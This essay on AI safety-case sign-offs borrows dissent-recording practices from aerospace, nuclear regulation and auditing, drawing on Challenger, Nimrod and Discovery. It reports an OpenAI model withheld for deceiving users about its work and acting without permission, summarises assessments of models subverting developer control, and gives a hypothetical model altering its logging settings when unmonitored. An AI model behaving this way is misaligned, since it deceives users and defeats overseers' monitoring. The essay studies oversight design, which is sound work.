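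The duty falls on a company, so it settles who answers to the regulator but not who inside the company must be convinced. The offshore rules do give workers a part by requiring the safety case to summarise how the duty holder consulted their safety representatives. AI developers could easily copy this by adding a paragraph that states which teams they consulted and when. Readers could then notice if the company had left out the people who run the monitoring.

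### Responsibility under the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility within the company. Some people manage the risks, and others support and monitor that work. A supervisory body, such as the board, oversees it, and auditors or other assurance providers tell that body whether the measures for managing the risks are adequate.

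This division should prevent the head of monitoring from being the only person who assures the board that the monitoring works. It helps less when two qualified people disagree. A developer has to explain to EU officials why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. But the code doesn't require it to report whether its own experts agreed.

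OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with Californian law, while OpenAI Ireland is the official provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI's leadership could therefore accept a model's risks, with both a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Irish directors overseeing that decision. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework what would happen if the Irish directors doubted a case that the leadership had approved. The Irish directors could provide a real second opinion only if they received the full evidence and had their own experts to interpret it.

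### Accounts that executives certify in person

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer states that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the controls that bring important information to them, and certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving managers.

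The statements in an accounting certificate cover the evidence, the conclusion and part of the procedure, so a signatory can't easily claim later to have meant only one of them. They don't cover accepting a risk, because investors decide for themselves whether to buy the shares. An AI approver often accepts a risk for people who have never heard of the model, and a certificate copied from accounting would omit that acceptance.

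The certificate needs the words "to my knowledge" because no chief executive can check every invoice, but they make it depend on what colleagues choose to report. Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs admitted taking part in a large accounting fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although a judge in a later civil case found that he had taken part in the fraud.

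Many companies therefore have the heads of divisions and finance teams certify their own figures before the two executives sign. The Act does not require this sub-certification. A manager who has to certify a figure is more likely to ask where it came from, and her refusal warns the executives that something is wrong. But sub-certification would not have stopped a fraud that involved the finance chiefs themselves. It can also become a quarterly routine that mainly gives executives someone to blame.

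### Certifying an AI safety case claim by claim

An AI developer could ask the person who knows most about each claim to certify it. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding model that can change its software. The head of training might certify how many training tasks her team checked for rewards that encourage harmful behaviour, and how many it did not check. The head of evaluations might certify that the safety case includes every test his team ran, even those that went badly. The head of monitoring might certify what share of sessions her system recorded, when it was down, and how quickly staff responded to alerts.

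Each certificate should separate what the signer knows from what she concludes, so that she can certify the facts while rejecting the claim they are meant to support. The head of monitoring might write, "We recorded 98 percent of sessions over the past 90 days. I do not think this would catch a slow attempt at sabotage." If the form had only a box marked "monitoring is adequate", she would have to hide her opinion or hold up the whole document.

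OpenAI has recently agreed to something similar with outsiders. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, the company signed agreements in November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about whether models might work against their developers:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
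- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That rule would be useful for any certificate, because readers can learn from a refusal to vouch for something. But OpenAI attests as a company, so readers still won't know which employee was willing to vouch for the claim. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

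Apollo's four claims also show how certifying each claim separately can go wrong. One team could honestly certify that it had seen no attempts, and another that its detector had passed its tests, without either noticing that both claims assume the models think aloud truthfully. Somebody therefore has to certify the argument that connects the claims. The approver could do this, but the internal reviewers are probably better placed because they have already looked for single mistakes that would undermine several claims.

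When each signatory certifies only part of a safety case, a risk can be left out of every certificate. For example, a model might persuade an employee to copy files for it. The security and monitoring teams might each consider this the other's responsibility, so both could sign accurate certificates that don't mention it. A company can reduce this danger by asking each signatory to name the most serious risk outside their own certificate.

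Staff under pressure may also narrow their statements until they are true but useless. For example, someone might certify that "monitoring operated as designed" without addressing whether the design was good. The company could compare the certificates with the estimates it collected before anyone drafted the case. If the head of monitoring privately put the risk at 4 percent and later signed without reservations, the neutral person who collected the estimates should ask her what changed.

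### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave *The Wall Street Journal* two reasons, which Mowshowitz quotes. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

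A refusal like this makes later approvals more informative. Suppose outsiders think it equally likely that a company's approver is a rubber stamp or a serious judge who would reject one model in five. After five approvals and no refusals, they should think there is only about a 25 percent chance that the approver is a serious judge. A single refusal would rule out a rubber stamp, unless the approver refuses only when doing so does the company little harm.

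OpenAI may have lost fairly little by dropping this model, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to train later models from the same base. But it still gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, and its researchers' objections evidently influenced the decision.

OpenAI has described the decision in different ways. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described it as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Both explanations may be true, since customers also dislike being deceived. But because customers wouldn't have liked this model, dropping it is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop a model they wanted.

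A company should record a refusal as carefully as an approval. Jain's two reasons are a good start. The record should also include who decided, which results fell below which limits, and whether anyone who had seen the evidence argued for release. If OpenAI builds another model on the same base, its approver could then check whether further training had fixed the deception or the company had become more willing to accept it.

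## Three earlier sign-offs: Challenger, Nimrod and Discovery

AI developers have published very little about approvals granted despite an objection. Aerospace has better records. Official inquiries and NASA documents describe three sign-offs in enough detail to compare the signed papers with what the people involved knew and believed.

### Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber rings, called O-rings, should have sealed. A private contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the rocket motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

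The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had formally followed its readiness procedure. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and managers at successively higher levels then did the same. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, signed on January 9, and again on January 15 with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, although hot gas had damaged them on several earlier flights. Because of this damage, Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on further launches in 1985, then waived it six times in a row. The officials who ran the final review did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

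On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (-3°C). The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rings harden and may seal too slowly. He compared it to sealing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. When somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot on the colder flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

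George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that a new temperature limit might delay the flight until April. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took half an hour.

During this break, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again with photographs and a sketch, but gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision without polling the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

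The managers argued that rings had still sealed in tests with cuts about three times as deep as the worst damage from any flight, and they expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. But Lund later told the Commission that he hadn't noticed the burden of proof switch that evening. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready, but this time its staff tried to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't.

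Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed, but he thought he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide. An approver can easily be wrong to take silence at the end of a long meeting as agreement.

Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission's hearing in February 1986 that he had expected to sign it but refused, because he thought the engineers who understood the problem best should make the recommendation. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald to sign. Kilminster signed instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, he acknowledged in the document that cold could impair the seals but said the backup seals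 should prevent a dangerous leak. He did not mention that his engineers still opposed the launch.

McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay because of the seals, the ice on the launch pad and a storm around the ships that would recover the boosters. The two men promised to pass on his concerns, and late that night they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. They told him about the ships and the ice but not the seals. McDonald walked in with the signed fax during the call and assumed that they had already told Aldrich about the seals.

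At five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas understood that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the launch. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, said they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

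The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that Mulloy's level of management apparently believed the seals had an ample safety margin. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter resolved at his level and saw no rule violation that would require him to report it. He may not have intended to hide anything, but each person passed on the conclusion without the disagreement, so the next person up had no reason to ask about it.

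Some objections also failed because of their wording. McDonald had said that cold was bad for both rings but much worse for the first, and Hardy took this as a point in favour of launching, since it implied that the second ring was in a good position to seal. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the pad. Rockwell's division president thought this meant no, while Aldrich took it as a reservation about a small extra risk. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, though ice did not cause the accident. An AI researcher who writes "we cannot rule out sabotage" risks being misread in the same way, and should add "so I would not release it" if that is what she means.

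### Nimrod, September 2006

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. He published his Nimrod Review, with 90 recommendations, on October 28, 2009 (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

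The Nimrod had a safety case, which should have identified the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in extracts from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the Review's main criticisms. The critical fire hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the work properly and that they could sign it off.

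The Ministry's team relied on BAE, the manufacturer, to know the aircraft and on QinetiQ, the independent adviser, to catch mistakes. QinetiQ relied on the Ministry's team to know what it was accepting. The inquiry found that neither the team nor QinetiQ had read BAE's reports properly. The involvement of three organisations made the case look well checked, but each was relying on work that another had not done. Many of the people involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

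In the Nimrod case, the warning was a label in a list of hazards, not an objection from an engineer like Boisjoly that someone had to overrule. No one with authority pressed for an answer, and no single person was clearly accountable for whether the safety case was finished. The inquiry named and criticised ten individuals across the three organisations, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes.

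The military had introduced safety cases only in 2002, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, so its staff had little experience with them, and AI developers have even less. An AI approver should ask which of a safety case's claims are still unfinished and who has read the evidence for the rest before she considers whether the case is convincing.

### Discovery, July 2006

In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew after a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Another large piece came off on the next flight, in 2005, without hitting the shuttle. NASA removed that section of foam before the following mission, Discovery's STS-121. But it kept the "ice-frost ramps", the foam that covers more than 30 brackets on the tank and prevents ice from forming. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that a proposed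 redesign had done worse than the old ramps in a wind tunnel.

NASA classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that their foam would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's 17 remaining flights (Harwood, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, 2006). Some engineers thought the label was too severe. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

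Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, said at NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) that he had put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he didn't think he should accept such a risk alone. His superiors therefore had to decide, whereas Mulloy had waived the constraint on Challenger's boosters at his own level.

About 250 people filled the room for the two-day review, and others followed it from overflow rooms. At the end, Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, polled the board. Everyone recommended launching except Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer.

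Both men still had to sign the flight certificate, which was printed with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Harwood reports that they crossed these words out and wrote their own. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but did not intend to appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor also wrote that he was no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal the Administrator's acceptance of the risk and concurred with proceeding.

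O'Connor's note looks contradictory, since he had just crossed out a sentence saying he concurred. He probably meant that he would not have launched but accepted the Administrator's right to do so. In a joint statement from NASA (2006), the two men said they wanted a new ramp before the flight but believed the crew could return safely. They also wrote that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" (quoted in *NASA’s Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision*).

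The Administrator, Michael Griffin, gave his reasons at NASA's briefing. He did not accept that a catastrophe was "probable", because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had not caused either of the two shuttle losses. If foam damaged Discovery, he expected the crew to reach orbit safely, inspect the damage and wait on the station if necessary. NASA estimated it could launch a second shuttle, Atlantis, about 41 days after calling for it, and the station could support the stranded crew for about 82 days.

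Griffin also considered the schedule. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed about 16 more flights to finish the station. If it waited for new ramps, it might have to rush several flights in the final year. Gerstenmaier added that engineers did not yet understand how the foam failed, so a hurried redesign could be worse than the existing one. He said they needed data from a flight to improve the design.

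Griffin accepted a risk to the programme but believed he was not risking the crew. He said that if NASA lost another shuttle, he would move to shut the programme down. He did not try to change the minds of O'Connor and Scolese. He said that the Administrator makes the decision after hearing from advisers, and that NASA would not need an Administrator if a launch required everyone's agreement. He thought their job was to judge this flight, while he also had to consider the next four years.

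His argument from the flight record is partly right. If a catastrophe were more likely than not over 16 flights, each flight would carry a risk of at least 4.2 percent, and the chance of 114 flights without one would be below 1 percent. So he had good grounds for rejecting the word "probable". But 114 flights without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 2.6 percent per flight, or about 34 percent over 16 flights. These figures assume that every flight was equally risky.

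The rescue plan had a weakness too. NASA intended to keep the old ramps for the next few flights, so if foam had crippled Discovery, Atlantis would presumably have launched with the same foam. Griffin mentioned that NASA could also ask Russia for its Soyuz spacecraft, which did not have this weakness.

Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17.

### Who heard the objection, and who answered for the decision

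| | Challenger | Nimrod | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the objection reach the person deciding? | No. It stopped at Marshall | No individual objector, and the open hazards did not prevent acceptance | Yes, in the meeting and in writing |
| Did the paper show it? | The fax mentioned the cold but not the engineers' opposition | The hazards were marked open, but BAE presented the work as complete | Yes, in both men's own words |
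| Was one person answerable? | Formally, but the top officials lacked the facts | No, three organisations shared the work | Yes, the Administrator |

Griffin was in the room, so he would have known about the objections without the handwritten notes. The notes mattered more for everyone else, because nobody who had seen them on Discovery's certificate could have told a superior that the chief engineer agreed. Before the Challenger launch, Reinartz could give Lucas the impression that Thiokol was unanimous because nothing on Kilminster's fax contradicted it.

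Making one person answerable is also not enough. NASA officials with the authority to stop the Challenger launch would have had to answer for it, but they never heard the strongest argument against it.

Griffin's decision should be judged on what he knew in June 2006, not on Discovery's safe landing. Even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been one in 20, it would still have come home 19 times out of 20. Mulloy made the mistake of judging by outcomes on the night before Challenger's launch, when he argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. At 95 percent confidence, 24 successes are compatible with a risk as high as 12 percent per flight, and none of those flights had tested O-rings below 53°F. Griffin knew what he was accepting, but reasonable people could still think he should have waited for the new ramps.

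Three selected cases can't prove that recording dissent prevents accidents. Inquiries investigate disasters, so they produce detailed accounts of suppressed objections that preceded deaths, and far fewer of those that turned out to be mistaken. Discovery's managers also remembered the recent loss of Columbia, and their crew had a refuge in orbit. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about the launch without that refuge.

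Challenger does support the narrower conclusion that the officials could not act on an objection they never heard, however brave they were. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch, although people may overestimate their own courage after an accident.

### How AI developers differ

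Thiokol and BAE were commercial companies assessing the safety of their own products, but each had a government customer that could reject the assessment. Most AI developers have nobody outside the company who can block a launch, so their approvers are in some ways more like Mason than Griffin. An outside authority can also fail. Marshall's managers pushed for the Challenger launch, and the Ministry of Defence accepted an unfinished safety case for the Nimrod.

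AI developers also lack the failure statistics of older industries. NASA could count 114 flights, photograph the foam on earlier tanks and dissect a tank's insulation an eighth of an inch at a time, and its experts still disagreed. AI researchers have much less evidence, so many will be in Boisjoly's position, with a good reason to worry but no way to quantify the risk. If their managers ask them to prove that the model is dangerous, they will usually fail. The company should write down who has to prove what before the meeting starts, because Lund realized only days later that the burden of proof had switched.

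A flight certificate covered one mission of about two weeks. Approval for an AI model may cover months of use by millions of people, some of whom will use it in ways nobody tested. The approver won't get a new certificate for each use, so she needs to know which new evidence would lead her to reopen the decision.

AI companies don't always have a fallback like the space station. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers if it notices the harm in time, but it can't switch off copies that outsiders have downloaded. An approver who wants to accept a risk as openly as Griffin did should name a fallback and check that it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the model's other safeguards.

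## Recording disagreement beside the company's position

Discovery's flight certificate showed both NASA's decision and the disagreement of two senior officials. An AI developer could publish something similar. AI companies already use a few methods to keep individuals' views separate from the company's decision, and they could borrow others from nuclear regulation, auditing and central banking.

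### Whose words they are

A company can name the people who wrote its safety case, as Anthropic did for its pilot report. Readers can then judge the authors' expertise, and the company will find it harder to publish reasoning that nobody on its staff would defend. But readers may assume that every author believes every sentence, even if an executive rewrote the conclusion just before publication. An author who objects may ask to have their name removed, so a name that disappears between drafts is a warning, though only insiders will notice it.

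A company can act as the author itself, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommended, and still list who drafted each part.

A safety case can also state whose view it expresses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, did this in a study of whether its own staff feared retaliation. The study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), states that it includes every idea its working group raised, but that the group did not agree on all of them. A safety case could similarly say, "The chief executive holds this conclusion. The evaluation team stands behind the section on tests. Other contributors have not all endorsed the rest." Readers would then know that "we are confident" doesn't mean that all the staff are. But if developers use the same wording for every model, readers can't tell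 a case that everyone supports from one that half the team rejects.

Certifying a case claim by claim gives more detail and stops the company from treating a signature on one test result as support for the whole case. Because this can leave some claims unsigned, the company can list the claims the case depends on and check that someone has signed each one.

### Reviews, polls and separate approvers

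Anthropic published an internal review with its pilot report, so readers could see criticism from people who had access to the full text. Publishing such a review makes it hard for a company to imply that its staff all agree. It works less well if the authors and reviewers settle their main differences privately before publication. A review that raises only weaknesses the report already admits is a reason for suspicion.

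A company could also poll its staff anonymously and publish the full spread of answers. The US Federal Reserve does this four times a year, in a chart with one unlabelled dot for each policymaker's view of where interest rates should be. It announces the committee's decision separately and names anyone who voted against it. Anthropic's staff surveys are fairly similar, but the company published how many people chose each answer, not the probability each person had in mind.

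Publishing the spread of estimates keeps one number from representing everyone, but it offers little anonymity in a small group, where colleagues can probably guess who wrote 10 percent. When the NRC released its study, it blacked out response rates and answers from a survey of people who had filed objections, because there were so few of them that the figures might have identified someone. If assessors don't trust the anonymity, many may decline to answer, or their estimates may cluster just below the company's limit.

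Separating authors from approvers prevents people from approving their own work. At Anthropic, experts draft the risk report and two executives decide whether it is adequate. Greenblatt thinks outsiders should ideally write it. Separation fails if the approvers tell the authors which conclusion they need, or know too little to challenge the case. One sign of failure is that the approvers never send a case back.

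AI developers have made the least progress on the dissent record, a preserved statement of who disagreed with which claim, why, and how the approver answered. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs call for dissents. Anthropic passes staff comments to its board, but its approvers don't have to answer them. With a full record, an objection can't be lost before it reaches senior decision-makers, as the Thiokol engineers' objection was. An approver can still defeat the record's purpose by writing an answer that would fit any objection, such as "considered and rejected".

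| Design | At an AI developer | Proposed or borrowed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named authors | In use: Anthropic's pilot | DeepMind's reviewers propose the organisation as author | Names disappear between drafts |
| Statement of whose view it is | In part: Anthropic's pilot announcement | Borrowed: the NRC's study | The same wording every time |
| Limited attestation | In part: OpenAI may attest to facts for Apollo | Borrowed: accounting | Load-bearing claims that nobody signed |
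| Published internal review | In use: Anthropic's pilot | | Only objections the report already concedes |
| Dissent record with an answer | Not known to be in use | OpenAI proposes dissents; the answer comes from the NRC | Answers that would fit any objection |
| Anonymous poll | In part: Anthropic's survey counts | Borrowed: the Federal Reserve | Missing answers, or estimates just below the limit |
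| Separate approvers | In use: Anthropic | Greenblatt proposes outside authors | No case ever goes back |

### How the NRC handles an objection to a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, it circulates the draft to staff for their agreement, which it calls concurrence. Anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft, or whose agreement it needs, can file a "non-concurrence". The directive that the NRC (2020) approved for this sets out the following steps:

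1. The employee first discusses the problem with her supervisor.
2. If that doesn't settle it, she fills in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the NRC's mission and what she would do instead. She can ask for a written answer, and ask managers to consider making the form public. A programme manager checks the form and may arrange a meeting with the person who makes the decision, in case they can settle the matter informally.
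3. Her supervisor reads the form and can add comments or join the objection.
4. If she wants a written answer, a neutral coordinator summarises her objection and she corrects the summary until they agree on it. The coordinator then writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow.
5. The form goes to everyone whose agreement the document needs. People who have already agreed can change their minds.
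6. A manager, normally the one above the person who will sign the document, considers the objection and signs the form. The signer can then issue the document.

The cover sheet of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) non-concurrence form records whether the employee who objected now agrees, still objects, or still objects but accepts some of the changes. She still has to do her assigned work on the document. The NRC keeps the forms and has made some public, such as the *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010*.

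An AI developer should copy the agreed summary, because people easily answer a weaker objection than the one a colleague made. It should also copy the rule that sends the form back to everyone, because an engineer who agreed on Monday might change her mind after reading what the head of monitoring wrote on Tuesday. When a document goes to the NRC's commissioners, the form has to go with it, so that they don't wrongly think a concern has been resolved, as William Lucas did with Thiokol's.

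The process also lets an employee who disagrees ask to come off the list, and the NRC then deletes her entry from the official copy. Her supervisor has to tell the signer about her disagreement, but someone who reads the document later will see only the names of people who agreed.

The process is also weaker when the NRC's most senior staff official is the one signing, because one of his subordinates normally handles the objection. A company whose chief executive signs safety cases would have the same problem, and should probably have a board member handle objections instead.

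### Challenging a settled position

NRC staff can also challenge a position the agency has already adopted, by filing a "differing professional opinion". Under the directive from the NRC (2023), the employee explains how her view differs from the established one and what could happen if the agency ignores it. A panel, normally of three experts, then investigates. She can suggest members, and the panel should normally include one of her choices. Its chair can't be her supervisor, and as far as possible its members should not have helped form the position she disputes.

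The panel's report isn't binding. The head of the office that produced the original document usually makes the decision and has to explain it in writing. Giving that person the decision is the weakest part of the process, because they may have a stake in the answer. An employee who loses can appeal to the senior staff official or, in some cases, the commissioners.

The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about 42 weeks in total. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, so an AI developer on the NRC's timetable might not answer an objection until after it had replaced the model. The developer would need a process that takes days, or a rule that limits the model's use until the panel reports.

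### What happened to people who objected

The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. In an agency-wide survey, 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process. The NRC found this encouraging, but if only one person knows about a serious flaw, and she is typical of the staff, there is a 15 percent chance she won't use the process to report it.

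People who had filed non-concurrences described much worse experiences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives the results of an NRC survey from the previous year. Three quarters of the respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 percent felt excluded from work, 25 percent thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said that the NRC had fully considered their views before deciding.

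These figures record what people believed had happened to them. Some may have been heading for a poor review anyway, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both objection processes for many years, wrote the NRC's 2018 study. It concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, read the same study as proof of a "chilled work environment" (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018).

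The study argues that employees who believe a colleague suffered for objecting will keep quiet whether or not she did. That seems right, and it means that a company can't repair the damage just by proving that it had other reasons for giving her a poor review.

*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two NRC processes. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked, while those who decided on the objections mostly complained about the time and effort involved. Harrison recommended a more flexible process for minor issues and an ombudsman to help with conflicts. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also recommends that the NRC continue to match its response to each issue's safety significance.

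Harrison notes that the US Food and Drug Administration got better results in staff surveys after it made differing opinions much more visible. He also warns against judging such a process by the number of objections, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A developer that receives none might have an excellent safety case or staff who are afraid to object. Neither survey results nor objection counts show how often an objection improved a decision, which a developer would most want to know before copying the process.

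### Disagreement inside an audit team

Auditors also have to record disagreement, but they keep the record private. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires audit teams to document internal disagreements about the final conclusions on significant matters and to explain how they resolved each one. Anyone who still disagrees should add their own objection to the file.

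A second reviewer, from outside the team, then examines the main judgements and must give approval before the firm issues its report. After a set deadline, nobody can delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds to it must give the date, their name and the reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years. Investors see only the firm's opinion, but inspectors can also read the file.

The case of Carl Bass shows why people who disagree should write their own objections. Bass, an accounting specialist at Arthur Andersen, opposed several of the ways Enron wanted to account for its deals. The partners in charge of the audit overruled him, and memos in the firm's files recorded him as agreeing. Andersen took him off Enron work in 2001 after Enron complained about him.

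International auditing standards are stricter than the American rule in one respect, because the partner in charge can't date the report until the team has resolved its differences. That stops a firm from signing during a serious argument, but it also puts pressure on the last person who disagrees. The American rule suits AI better because researchers may disagree about a model for years, and a company that had to wait for them to agree would probably get them to say they agreed when they didn't.

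Since the files are confidential, outsiders can't easily count how often auditors use this right. An AI developer that copied the rule would need someone to do the inspectors' job, or nobody outside the company would read the objections.

### Reporting a breach and disputing a conclusion

Anthropic has a channel for a different purpose, reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board. The company promises to investigate reports and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. It has also said that it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

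This is useful to someone who finds that a team skipped a required test. If everyone followed the rules, it does little for an employee who thinks the risk is 10 percent when the company has reported it as very low. An investigator would find no breach of the policy and close the case. The employee also can't be sure that the promise against retaliation covers her, because she hasn't reported a breach.

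If she argued that the report breaks Anthropic's promise to be candid, she would be accusing her colleagues of misconduct when she only thinks they are mistaken, and they would be much less likely to listen. Her complaint would also go to the officer, who is one of the two people whose judgement she disputes.

Anonymous reporting works well for breaches, because an investigator doesn't need to know who complained to check whether a team ran a test. A judgement about risk is harder to assess without knowing what evidence the person has seen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general and doesn't accept them on its non-concurrence form. An employee who wants to hide her identity when filing a differing professional opinion can ask a manager to submit it and pass on questions. An AI developer could do the same, and let disagreement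 about a conclusion go to the board with the approver's answer attached.

### A sample sign-off record

Suppose the company with the six assessors decides to launch. It had set a 1 percent limit on the chance of serious harm to its own systems that monitoring would miss for at least a week, and had decided, before seeing the estimates, to pool them by taking the median. Its sign-off record might look like this.

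| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company's position | "The company judges that the chance of this harm within 12 months of launch is below 1 percent. This is the chief executive's judgement. Some of our assessors disagree." |
| Spread of views | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 percent. Two are above the limit and one is at it. The median is 0.75 percent and the mean 2.3 percent. All six estimates predate the lock described below. |
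| Objection, assessor at 10 percent | "With monitoring off, the model changed its logging settings in 3 of 40 test sessions. We would miss a slow attempt that began this way. I would not launch." |
| Objection, assessor at 2 percent | "I share this concern, and would launch to a few customers first." |
| Approver's answer | "The three sessions are real. We have since locked the logging settings, and the model did not change them in 60 further sessions. A smaller launch would not help, because the model would have the same access to our systems." |
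| Replies | At 10 percent: "The lock closes one route. I still object." At 2 percent: "I accept the answer." |
| Signatory | The chief executive, who did not write the case: "I have read the case, the reviews and the objections. I believe the risk is below 1 percent and accept it until March 1." |
| Reopen if | The model changes its logs, monitoring is down for more than 24 hours, or an assessor brings new evidence. The head of security checks every week and can suspend the model. |

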